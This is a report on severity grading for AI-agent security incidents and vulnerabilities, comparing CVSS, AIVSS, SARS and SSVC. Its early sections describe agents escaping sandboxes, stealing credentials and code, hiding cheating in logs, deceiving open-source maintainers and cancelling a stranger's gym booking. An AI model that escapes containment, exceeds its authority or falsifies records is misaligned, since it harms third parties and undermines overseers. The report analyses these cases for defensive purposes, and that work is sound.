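| From 8 July | Agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages through the package server | Code stays in its sandbox | High |
| 8 July | Sandboxed agents reached the public internet | Code stays in its sandbox | High |
| 9 July | An agent took full control of the virtual machine beneath its sandbox | Code stays in its sandbox | Critical |
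| 10–13 July | Agents used other people's credentials on Hugging Face | Actions need authority | High |
| 11 July | A Hugging Face production worker disclosed usable keys | Secrets stay in their zone | Critical |
| 11–13 July | Agents ran code on 41 production workers and gained administrator-level access to a cluster | Code stays in its sandbox | Critical |
| 12–13 July | Agents copied private data and four private code repositories | Secrets stay in their zone | High |
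| 13 July | Agents stole the package server's signing key and forged administrator credentials | Actions need authority | Critical |
| 19 July | Agents read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI | Secrets stay in their zone | Critical |

A worker here is a program that processes datasets for Hugging Face's users. The last row covers the activity of 19 July, which OpenAI treats as separate from the attack on Hugging Face but includes because it set off the alert that began the response.

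Two rows need some judgement. The agents didn't need to exploit a flaw to exchange messages, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential for the package server. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, put the number of agents that communicated this way at roughly 1,200. No check failed, but a map that keeps the sandboxes apart requires a check between them, so the report counts as a missing check. The move to the internet stays rated high even though an agent then found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Anyone online could have read that dataset, so OpenAI's network block wasn't protecting those credentials.

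The fourth invariant, accurate records, seems to have held. Some models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but none affected the logs available to its graders and monitors.

Much of this account comes from OpenAI alone. Redwood Research studied the models' behaviour with METR but did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report. However, Hugging Face's evidence supports the link between the two companies' findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found, and OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation.

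The victim's first account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), was narrower. Published on 16 July, it reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It did not mention copied code repositories or identify the model responsible, and the company was still assessing the damage. A grader using only this disclosure would have rated the incident critical because code ran on a production worker, but could not have listed everything that needed attention. An early incident grade should therefore include a date and the words "under investigation".

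### What the levels leave out

The table rates the compromise of one worker as critical, the same as the compromise of 41. That is reasonable for choosing a level, because a single production worker was enough to expose usable keys, but the level doesn't reflect the amount of cleanup. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised nodes and analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. An incident record needs to include the number of compromised workers and logged events alongside the level.

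It also needs to state that the safeguards were off. A company using GPT-5.6 Sol through an ordinary OpenAI product doesn't face the same likelihood of this behaviour, so it should not read the grade as a forecast. However, the missing safeguards made no difference to what Hugging Face lost.

Detection time is another omission. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the server had gone down, responders found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) notes that the rebuild wiped the agents' message board before anyone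 understood its importance, and that the agents had a new one within two days.

OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, nine days after they first ran code there. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Delay doesn't change the severity of any flaw, and the incident's grade already includes the harm that accumulated during the delay. The warning on 27 June offers a more useful lesson. Under the scheme, agents that use a package server to get around their network limits have broken the sandbox invariant, and the break is graded high or above even if no one yet understands why they did it. By 27 June the agents also had administrator access to the server, which is graded critical. A written rule like this might have led the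 staff to stop the run, although that is easy to claim in hindsight. OpenAI now plans to page responders at any hour when an agent violates a critical security boundary, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

### The package server, the environment and the incident

The table doesn't show who has to repair what. JFrog had to fix the package server, OpenAI its test environment and Hugging Face the way it processed datasets. Some Hugging Face users had left credentials on the public internet. If "the OpenAI incident" got one grade, none of them would have a clear task, so the flaws need separate grades.

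JFrog's release notes, as ToolsLib (2026) reports them, warn that several of the server's flaws could combine into a critical attack if anonymous access is on. That setting is off by default. The published scores range widely:

- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65618* (2026) gives 6.5 (medium) to a flaw that lets an attacker make the server send unauthorised requests.
- CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026) gives 8.8 (high) to one that lets an attacker gain extra privileges.
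- MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921* also records 8.8, for a flaw credited to an OpenAI employee.
- Tenable's *JFrog Artifactory < 7.111.18* (2026), an entry for a vulnerability scanner, rates the batch 9.8 (critical).

The vectors behind Tenable's 9.8 and the two 8.8 scores differ only in the privileges an attacker needs, which are none for the 9.8 and a low-privileged account for the 8.8s. This difference meant little in OpenAI's environment until early July, because many of the sandboxes started with a shared credential for the server. OpenAI then removed that credential from new research workloads. The proposed scheme rates a flaw as critical if it gives an ordinary account administrator rights, because whoever controls a package server can influence what other systems install. A flaw that only makes the server send forbidden requests starts at high. CVSS gives it a medium score, probably because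 a base score can't reflect that one customer used the server as the only route out of a sandbox.

OpenAI's report gives a CVE number for only one of the server's flaws, CVE-2026-66384. The agents used it to replace a trusted software image with their own, not to get out. OpenAI found no sign that any other workload ran the replacement. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) lists a score of 5.3 and records that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 27 August. A customer who patches only high and critical flaws would have skipped it. The listing raises the flaw's priority, but its severity score was arguably too low even before then, because a system that trusts the image's name would run the attacker's code.

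The environment's design is harder to grade, but critical fits better than high. The package server could fetch files from the internet for sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, so one flaw in the server was enough to open a route for all of them. The scheme lowers a grade by one level if an attacker first needs a separate flaw, which would put the design at high. But OpenAI built this environment to contain agents whose assigned work was finding unknown flaws, so it had to withstand the discovery of one. OpenAI has since moved high-risk model code into virtual machines behind two independent layers of network isolation, so a single flaw should no longer be enough.

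The incident as a whole is critical based on its completed effect, because agents obtained production keys and private code they had no right to, and installing JFrog's update doesn't retrieve either. However, Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and nobody merged the code change that agents proposed in one private repository. The 956 secrets at OpenAI belong in a second incident record, since they had a different owner and the agents read them six days after the main intrusion ended. Combining the two records might lead Hugging Face's customers to believe that the company had lost those 956 secrets.

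### Intent in similar incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left a connection open, so the models reached the internet without breaking out of the environment.

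Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, which is not a dependable estimate of p. Four of the six runs involved the same scenario, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The chance was far higher than average in that scenario and may have been close to zero in most others.

The three models behaved differently once there was evidence that their targets were real:

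- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed in about an hour. It considered that this might be a real attack, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
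- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

The proposed scheme grades both the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents as critical because usable credentials reached someone with no right to them. Grading by intent would require deciding what each model believed and treating Mythos 5 more leniently, which would make little sense to the security company whose credentials it took. The third incident may also be critical, since the model read credentials from an exposed page, but its decision to stop probably limited the completed effect.

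Intent still matters for what happens next. A thief may sell stolen data, while a model looking for a test answer has no use for most of what it finds. A model that has learned to exceed its limits may do so again in the next run, even after someone fixes the flaw it used. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a sensible view of the open connection, but a less sensible one of Opus 4.7's decision to continue.

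Meta disclosed a similar case in August, which Osmonbekov (2026) grouped with the earlier two in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*. Irregular had again left a test environment connected to the internet. In a Reuters report carried by Shepparton News, Irregular stressed that the case involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated technique. The same report cites a claim that Meta's model altered the other company's internal systems. If it did, the effect is critical regardless of how simple the method was.

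Google used harm and intent to decide whether to disclose its model's intrusions at all. Willison (2026), a software developer who collects such cases, quotes reporting that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, in one case after guessing passwords. Google knew by July but did not make the cases public until a newspaper asked in September. It argued that the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. Stopping is a good reason to give an incident a lower grade, but the model still crossed a trust boundary, and a company whose password a model can guess needs to know about it.

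An agent can take unauthorized actions without crossing a network boundary. Britain's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access in July, and Willison lists 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer, but it did not fool the maintainers. The sandbox invariant held because the institute had permitted the connection. The case still starts at high because the agent had no authority to deceive strangers.

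### A place on a gym's waiting list

In a much smaller case, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. Axios reports that the assistant found a flaw in the gym's booking system and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, the assistant found that customers could cancel each other's places, and it removed a stranger from the list. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) identifies the assistant as an OpenClaw agent.

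The assistant sent requests to an outside service, which accepted them without checking whose place it was cancelling. No sandbox failed and no credential leaked, so the only invariant at issue is that actions need authority. When an agent acts on an outside service without a required approval, the severity table starts at high. However, the scheme also allows medium for a limited breach, and this one affected a single place in a queue for a gym class, so medium is the better grade.

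The flaw in the gym's booking system should be graded separately. If a customer with an ordinary account can change one minor record, the CVSS 3.1 score is 4.3. If the same customer can cancel everyone's bookings, the integrity impact is High and the score rises to 6.5. The gym's software supplier has to fix the flaw whether an agent or a member uses it. For OpenClaw's maintainers, the question is whether their runtime should ask the user before it changes something that belongs to someone else.

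Intent is difficult to assign even here. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), whose explanation is AI-generated, describes the system as "used and misused". The user had asked for a better place in the queue but had not asked for anyone else to lose their place.

### Reversibility and authority

Australia's signals intelligence agency noted that, in the gym case, the user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it (ASD, 2026). Either fact could seem a natural basis for a severity grade.

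Reversibility depends on who is trying to reverse the action. The agent couldn't restore the stranger's place, but a member of the gym's staff probably could. Hugging Face could rebuild its compromised machines and replace its keys, but nobody can guarantee that the agents' copies of its private code can be made harmless. If reversibility determined the severity level, the copied code would rank above administrator control of a production cluster, even though that control helped the agents get the code. A grader also can't know which action an attacker will choose.

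Reversibility is more useful in grading incidents, where the action has already happened. A grader deciding between two levels can choose the higher one if nobody can undo the effect. Designers can also use it by having the runtime ask for approval before any action the agent cannot reverse. In the gym case, this rule would have given the user a chance to refuse.

Lack of authority helps decide whether a report counts, but it can't determine how serious the harm is, since the gym agent and OpenAI's agents both acted without it. The gym case also shows a gap in the scheme's third invariant, which requires the policy to permit an action for the person behind the request. Even if the user had clicked "approve", he would have had no right to cancel a stranger's place, just as OpenAI could not have authorised its agents to enter Hugging Face. The grader therefore also has to check whether the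 owner of the affected system or data had agreed.

Harm can also occur when the agent itself takes no unauthorised action. The Daily Perspective's *Meta's AI agent went rogue, exposing internal data to unauthorised engineers* (2026) describes an incident that Meta rated "Sev 1", its second-highest level. According to a statement quoted by Futurism, the agent had only answered a question, and an engineer then acted on the answer without further checks. By the table, the incident is also high severity, because private data reached people with no right to see it. If the engineer had permission to make the change, the runtime's policy check had no violation to block. The more likely flaw is a missing review step in Meta's procedure for changing access to data.

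## Scoring systems made for agents

CVSS has no metric for how much an agent may do on its own, though a customer might expect a flaw to be worse in an assistant that sends mail unsupervised than in one that asks first. Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, calls scoring the risk of agents one of the hardest problems in vulnerability management. OWASP's AIVSS raises a flaw's CVSS score according to the traits of the agent that contains it. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates v0.8 to 19 March 2026, and a search in December 2026 found no later version.

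### How AIVSS builds a score

OWASP illustrates the idea with SQL injection, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. AIVSS therefore starts from the CVSS 4.0 base score and adds an uplift for the agent. It doesn't accept CVSS 3.1 scores because the two versions' metrics aren't directly comparable.

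To work out the uplift, the grader rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in sandboxed or non-critical work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Reads and writes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as cloud or database control |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain language for looking things up | Plain language drives plans and tool calls |
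| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Narrow signals | Broad signals drive autonomous decisions |
| Non-determinism | Fixed rules | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Full trace of decisions | Partial logs | No way to trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switches, such as one account per tool | Takes on roles or crosses between customers |
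| Multi-agent | Works alone | One or two known agents | Complex groups of agents |
| Self-modification | None | Changes its own prompts or settings | Changes tools or control flow, or writes and runs code |

The sum of the ratings goes into two equations:

```
Uplift = (10 - CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS  = (CVSS + Uplift) × mitigation factor
```

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. OWASP argues that a published attack on an agent is almost as bad as an active one, because many such attacks are plain text that anyone can reuse. The mitigation factor is 1.00 (the default) for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. The grader rounds the result to the nearest tenth and uses the CVSS bands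 to assign the severity level.

### The example assistant in two deployments

If one company lets the example assistant act alone and another makes it ask before every action, Autonomy is 1 in the first deployment and 0 in the second. The other ratings are the same in both. The assistant rates 1 for Language, Context, Non-determinism and Persistence because it takes plain-language instructions, draws on mail and code, varies from run to run and keeps memory notes. It rates 0.5 for Tools, Opacity and Identity because its tools have limits, its logs don't show why the model made its choices and each service has its own token. It rates 0 for Multi-agent and Self-modification. The sums are 6.5 for the first deployment and 5.5 for the second.

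Flaw A, the key sent by email, has a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.7, which is 1.3 below the maximum of 10. When the assistant acts alone, the uplift is 1.3 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 0.82.

| Flaw | CVSS 4.0 | Acts alone | Asks before each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: key sent by email | 8.7 (high) | 9.5 (critical) | 9.4 (critical) |
| C: forged test receipt | 7.1 (high) | 8.9 (high) | 8.6 (high) |

The scores differ between the deployments by only 0.1 for Flaw A and 0.3 for Flaw C, and neither flaw changes level. Flaw C falls just short of critical. Raising any one factor by half a step would give it 9.1, and evidence of active attacks would give it 9.0. Self-modification could easily supply the half step. OWASP defines it as an agent's ability to alter its own code, prompts or tools, which the assistant lacks, but the rubric gives the full point to any agent that can "generate/execute code", as every coding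 assistant can.

Flaw A's score should also drop more than Flaw C's, but it drops less. A developer who has to approve each reply would see the API key in the draft and could stop it, yet Flaw A's score drops by only 0.1. Flaw C's score drops by three times as much, even though approval does nothing about that flaw, because the developer approves running a formatter and never sees the forged receipt. In the second deployment, the proposed scheme would lower Flaw A only to high, because the key still enters the model's context, and would leave Flaw C at critical.

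### Counting one safeguard several times

An approval prompt can lower an AIVSS score in three places. The grader can reduce Autonomy, mark User Interaction as Active in the CVSS baseline, and count the prompt as a mitigation. The procedure has no rule against doing all three for the same prompt.

| How the grader treats the approval prompt | Flaw A |
|---|---|
| No prompt: the assistant acts alone | 9.5 (critical) |
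| Autonomy falls to 0 | 9.4 (critical) |
| User Interaction also becomes Active, so the baseline is 6.9 | 8.6 (high) |
| The prompt also counts as a partial mitigation | 7.1 (high) |
| The prompt counts as a strong mitigation instead | 5.7 (medium) |

The mitigation factor has the largest effect because it multiplies the whole score, including the CVSS baseline. With partial mitigation, no flaw can score above 8.3, so none can be rated critical. With strong mitigation, the factor is 0.67 and the maximum score is 6.7, which is medium. A sandbox escape with a baseline of 9.4 would then score well below that baseline, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as a "risk floor". The 0.67 is provisional, and OWASP plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

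The factors can also count the same danger twice. When graders rate a flaw's impact on other systems in CVSS, they are supposed to consider everything the agent can reach through its tools, delegated authority and links to other agents. The Tools, Identity and Multi-agent factors then raise the score again for much the same reach. The Context factor also depends partly on Autonomy, because its top rating requires "autonomous decisions".

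Counting non-determinism towards severity has a different problem, because it can give a higher rating to an agent that is harder to attack. An agent that obeyed a hostile email every time would be predictable, so it would get a low rating on this factor. One that obeyed once in fifty attempts would get a higher rating, although an attacker would usually need many more emails to succeed against it. Unpredictable behaviour does make an agent harder to test, but the resulting uncertainty about the grade doesn't justify raising it.

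### Whether the order of flaws changes

The uplift is a share of the gap between the baseline and 10, so the higher a flaw's baseline, the less its score can rise. In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker takes over the agent that directs all the others. The factor sum is 9.5, the highest in the set, but the score rises by only 0.6, from 9.4 to 10.0. In another example, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. The factor sum is 6.5, and the score rises by 5.0, from 2.1 to 7.1.

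This keeps every score within the scale but pushes them closer together. By CVSS, three of the ten examples are critical, three high, three medium and one low. By AIVSS, seven are critical and three high. High scores make sense because the examples cover OWASP's own list of core agent risks, but the levels would give a team that received these ten reports little help in deciding where to start.

Rearranging the equations shows what happens to several flaws in one agent. With the mitigation factor at 1:

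```
AIVSS = 10k + (1 - k) × CVSS

where k = (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier
```

Flaws that share the same agent traits and threat multiplier have the same k. They keep their CVSS order, apart from ties caused by rounding, and the gaps between their scores shrink. For the assistant that acts alone, k is 0.63, which raises flaws B, A and C from CVSS scores of 9.4, 8.7 and 7.1 to 9.8, 9.5 and 8.9. The extra work does not help a maintainer decide which of the three to fix first.

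At high values of k, the score depends almost entirely on the agent's traits. With a factor sum of 9, as in one worked example, any flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is rated critical. Even a finding with a CVSS score of zero, meaning no security impact, would get 8.7 because the procedure makes no exception for it. OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent when the uplift is much larger than the baseline, and warns that patching alone "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". Under the formula, removing a flaw barely lowers the score, even though attackers can no longer use that flaw.

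OWASP says that amplification can significantly reorder findings. This can happen when flaws affect different agents, or when graders rate the factors separately for each flaw, as in the worked examples. The language factor is 0 for a malicious software library, for instance, because the attack doesn't use plain language. Even so, only one pair out of the ten changes places. A chain of failures across several agents rises from 7.1 to 9.4 and passes a deepfake impersonation, which rises from 7.4 to 9.3. Both final scores are in the critical band, and OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equal.

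AIVSS is more useful for comparing deployments than for comparing flaws. A company can see which of an agent's traits raise its score and restrict those first. OWASP also suggests that a committee use the scores, together with its own judgement, to classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk before release. AIVSS suits that decision because its scores mostly reflect the agent. It can also correct a CVSS score that looks too low. OWASP's untraceability example rises from 5.3 to 8.3, which agrees with the proposed scheme's high rating for missing records.

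### Ratings that aren't measurements

OWASP cautions that AIVSS scores are ordinal. They rank findings, but the gaps between scores have no fixed meaning, so the increase in harm from 5 to 6 need not equal the increase from 9 to 10. Graders should not average scores or rank flaws by decimals within a band.

The caution covers only the final score, but the same objection applies to the ratings that go into it. A rating of 0.5 means "partial", and there is no evidence that partial autonomy adds half as much danger as full autonomy, or exactly as much as memory within a session, which is also rated 0.5. The formula still adds and multiplies the ratings as if they were measured quantities. Ten factors with three possible ratings each allow 59,049 combinations, which the sum reduces to 21 values. An agent whose only traits are full autonomy and powerful tools gets a 2, the same as an agent with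 no tools that takes plain-language instructions and remembers past sessions.

The choice of bands makes this worse. OWASP treats scores of 9.4 and 9.7 as equal but 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningfully different, because a band boundary lies between them. Flaw C scores 8.93 before rounding, so a half-step change in one judgement can decide whether it is rated high or critical.

### SkillVetBench

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, propose a score that doesn't start from CVSS. They grade skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people publish for agents such as OpenClaw. A language model reads each package without running it and rates five properties from 0 to 3:

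- Instruction fidelity risk (IFR) is how far a user's text can change what the skill does.
- Data gravity (DG) is how sensitive the data is.
- Action irreversibility (AI) is how hard the skill's effects are to undo.
- Blast radius (BR) is how many people or systems the harm can reach.
- Chain amplification (CA) is how much more dangerous the skill becomes when combined with others.

The Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) is a weighted sum, scaled so that the maximum is 10:

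```
SARS = (2×IFR + 1.5×DG + 1.5×AI + 2×BR + 2×CA) / 2.7
```

The formula gives more weight to the properties that code scanners are least able to detect. The same model fills in a CVSS 4.0 vector, and ordinary software computes the score from it. The table compares the two scores for 78 known malicious skills and 22 harmless ones. The SARS column comes from putting the published average ratings into the formula.

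| Category | Average CVSS 4.0 | SARS |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 4.54 | 6.6 |
| Command injection | 4.16 | 6.3 |
| Privilege abuse | 4.08 | 6.2 |
| Prompt injection | 3.57 | 5.7 |
| Unsafe file operations | 2.62 | 5.2 |
| Supply chain | 2.30 | 5.1 |
| Data exposure | 1.84 | 5.1 |
| No issue | 0.00 | 1.7 |

SARS moves data exposure from low to medium and puts it well above the harmless skills. Hossain and colleagues explain that the danger often lies in written instructions, such as one to send data somewhere, for which CVSS has no metric. SARS is therefore useful for deciding which skills to examine more closely. It is less useful for grading them, because all seven malicious categories average between 5.1 and 6.6 and their order is almost the same as under CVSS. Only data exposure and supply chain change places, by about 0.02.

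The low CVSS average for data exposure probably results more from how the model filled in the vectors than from CVSS itself. Flaw A is also a leak, and it scores 8.7. Even a Low loss of confidentiality through an ordinary account scores 5.3, so an average of 1.84 probably includes many skills for which the model recorded no impact. SARS also doesn't always give the harsher grade. Among 1,299 evaluations on the project's public leaderboard in May 2026, CVSS rated 164 as high or critical, while SARS gave those ratings to 48.

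SARS also measures the harm a skill could do if misused, rather than a flaw in the skill. In a hypothetical example, Hossain and colleagues score a skill that searches a user's mailbox and deletes the messages they ask it to delete. It gets 7.2, or high, because it handles private mail, passes the user's text straight into its instructions and can't undo a deletion. The score is a reasonable warning about misuse, but no boundary has failed, so a report based on the score alone would not pass the triage test.

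Scores depend heavily on which model does the grading. On the labelled skills, the average SARS was 1.74 with one model and 5.57 with another, a larger difference than between categories. These were fairly small, older models, and current ones may well agree more. A model that only reads a skill can also miss instructions that the skill downloads later, and a hostile author can write text aimed at the grading model. In one case, a model marked a desktop-control skill as under active attack although it had only read the skill's files.

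Hossain and colleagues report that their system caught all 78 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 22 harmless ones, but their comparison table gives a precision of 0.96, which would mean about three false alarms. Even with no false alarms, 22 harmless skills are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 15%.

### An index of boundary failures

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, measure trust boundaries directly. They count a failure when a boundary's check accepts an input that then leads to an unauthorised gain in privilege. Dividing the failures by the number of crossings tested gives a failure probability for each boundary. Their index, which they call cumulative boundary instability (CBI), weights each probability by the boundary's impact and adds up the results:

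```
CBI = sum over all boundaries of (failure probability × impact)
```

The tests covered OpenClaw with three models, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick. The index averaged 0.18 in normal use, 0.46 under prompt injection, and 0.29 under injection with added defences, such as confirmation for powerful tools and stricter isolation. The defences removed about 60% of the increase the attacks caused. A maintainer could use the index to check whether a new version of a runtime resists the same attacks better than the previous version.

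It is less suitable for grading a single flaw, because multiplying probability by impact lets frequent small failures outweigh rare severe ones. Suppose the example assistant's secret store leaks a key in 2% of tests, with an impact of 1, and the container reveals file names in 40% of tests, with an impact of 0.1. The key leak adds 0.02 to the index and the file names add 0.04, so a maintainer who wanted to lower the index quickly would fix the file names first. The proposed scheme avoids this because success rates don't affect its severity levels.

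Jamshidi and colleagues say that impact can reflect the privileges gained, the credentials within reach and the actions a boundary permits, but they don't publish their weights. Without them, nobody else can recompute the index or compare it with a figure for another runtime. A sum also tends to grow as a grader divides a system into more zones, so a more careful map could make the same software look worse. The study didn't test attackers who adapt.

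Some of the study's other figures are inconsistent. One table shows the defences cutting privilege drift, a measure of unintended gains in authority, from 0.21 to 0.09, but another gives the reduction as 0.02. The study also reports that attackers compromised a single agent in 24% of trials, and a group of seven in 48% when at least half had to propose the same action. If each of seven agents fails in 24% of trials, the average is 1.68 failures per trial, so four or more can fail together in at most 42% of trials. The agents may have been easier to compromise in groups. The separate rates for the three models, 31% to 37%, would be more consistent with the 48%, but they are all higher than the 24% reported for a single agent.

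### Decision trees

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a score. The user answers a few multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and the combination of answers leads to an action. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, has published an SSVC model for AIVSS with four outcomes: defer (leave the flaw for now), scheduled (fix it in regular maintenance), out-of-cycle (fix it in extra maintenance) and immediate (fix it at once). One question is whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. The mildest answer applies only if there is no evidence of active exploitation and no public proof of concept. CISA's judgements of the OpenClaw and Semantic Kernel flaws, such as "partial" or "total" technical impact, are answers to SSVC questions.

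An invented tree for Flaw C could have just two questions.

| Does a merge rule accept the receipts? | Is there a public exploit or an active attack? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Defer |
| No | Yes | Scheduled |
| Yes | No | Out-of-cycle |
| Yes | Yes | Immediate |

Two customers with the same software can reach different decisions, and each can see which answer made the difference. In the tree, one answer can also change how much another matters. For example, an active attack on the receipts is an emergency only for a company whose merge rule relies on them. AIVSS can't represent this, because each factor adds the same amount whatever the others are.

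The proposed scheme's severity table is the same kind of lookup, from a zone and an invariant to a level. Neither method does arithmetic on ratings, so several mild answers can't cancel out a grave one, and graders who disagree can point to the answer in dispute. Both methods depend on the judgment of the people who filled in the table. For example, four questions with three answers each produce 81 combinations, and someone has to choose a sensible outcome for each.

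A rubric grades severity, while SSVC sets priority. A company can connect them by making the severity level one of the inputs to its decision tree, alongside exploitation and exposure. OWASP intends AIVSS and SSVC to work together in a similar way, with the tree turning a severity band into a decision about repairs. If the tree also includes exploitation, an active attack counts twice, because the AIVSS threat multiplier has already raised the score. A company can avoid this by keeping the multiplier at its default of 0.97 for every flaw and accounting for exploitation only in the tree.

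## Checking whether graders agree

A maintainer can test a grading scheme by having two people grade the same reports separately and comparing their grades. If the grades often differ, a flaw's level depends partly on who graded it. Nobody has yet tested the proposed scheme this way, but several studies have tested CVSS, and one has tested AIVSS.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two graders, Ana and Ben, apply the severity table to 50 reports about the example assistant. Neither sees the other's grades.

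| | Ben: critical | Ben: high | Ben: medium | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: critical | 13 | 7 | 0 | 20 |
| Ana: high | 2 | 15 | 3 | 20 |
| Ana: medium | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Ben's total | 15 | 25 | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 35 reports, or 70%, but some of that agreement could be luck. Ana rates 40% of the reports critical and Ben rates 30% critical. If they handed out grades at random in those proportions, both would choose critical 12% of the time. They would both choose high 20% of the time and medium 4%, for a total of 36%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders got beyond that:

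```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
      = (0.70 - 0.36) / (1 - 0.36)
      = 0.53
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A kappa above 0.6 conventionally counts as substantial agreement. With only 50 reports, the 95% confidence interval for Ana and Ben's kappa runs from about 0.33 to 0.73, so a small change between two tests is weak evidence that agreement has changed.

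In all 15 disagreements, the grades differ by one level. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for such near misses, and with the usual quadratic weights it is 0.72. That figure overstates agreement if a one-level difference changes a deadline. In ZeroClaw's policy, for example, moving from S1 to S0 halves the target time for releasing a fix. Reporting both weighted and unweighted kappa is safer.

Kappa can also be low when graders agree on nearly everything. Suppose two graders each rate 95 of 100 reports high and five critical, and they agree on 92. Chance alone would give about 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. The graders agree on just one critical report, which is a serious problem if the team uses critical ratings to decide who works through the weekend.

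Next, to find out where the disagreements come from, Ana and Ben write down the zone the effect reached, the invariant it broke and any reduction they applied for each of the 15 reports. They might discover that five of the seven reports that Ana graded critical and Ben graded high involve a token posted in a private channel that colleagues read. Ana treated a colleague as a stranger and Ben did not. The table never defines "stranger", so neither made a mistake, and the maintainer has to add a definition. The graders should then test the new wording on fresh reports, since they have already discussed the old ones. Graders can trace CVSS disagreements the same way by comparing vectors. For EchoLeak, for example, Microsoft and NVD differed on Scope and integrity.

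High agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right. Two people who learned from the same colleague can make the same mistake every time.

### How consistently people apply CVSS

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each with version 3.1. They chose common flaws and focused on metrics that experts had called difficult, so the results show where CVSS causes trouble but may overstate how much graders disagree in general.

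| Metric | Flaw | Approximate split |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Hostile web content in Google Chrome | 70% Network, 30% Local |
| Attack Vector | Hostile PDF in Adobe Acrobat | 60% Local, 40% Network |
| User Interaction | Attack code in a link the victim must click | 76% Required |
| User Interaction | Attack code stored on a page the victim visits | 58% Required |
| Scope | Each of five flaws | 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed |

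In the stored-code case, as when an assistant reads hostile mail because its user asked for a summary, graders must decide whether the victim's ordinary action counts as user interaction. They disagree. FIRST counts it in its examples, but about 30% of the participants had never read the CVSS documentation. Those who consulted it while scoring did better, but years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference.

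Graders agreed least on Scope, and hardly at all. Scope is the CVSS metric for whether harm crossed a trust boundary, so any scheme based on trust boundaries may have the same problem. CVSS graders have to work out for themselves where one security authority ends and another begins. A written map of the boundaries should therefore improve agreement under the proposed scheme, though this reasoning isn't evidence that it will.

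Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again. About 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one flaw. Of the 118 repeated grades, 51 were different, with 27 higher and 24 lower. Some graders may also work backwards from the score they want. One participant chose "Physical" as the attack vector for a minor weakness just to bring its score down to low.

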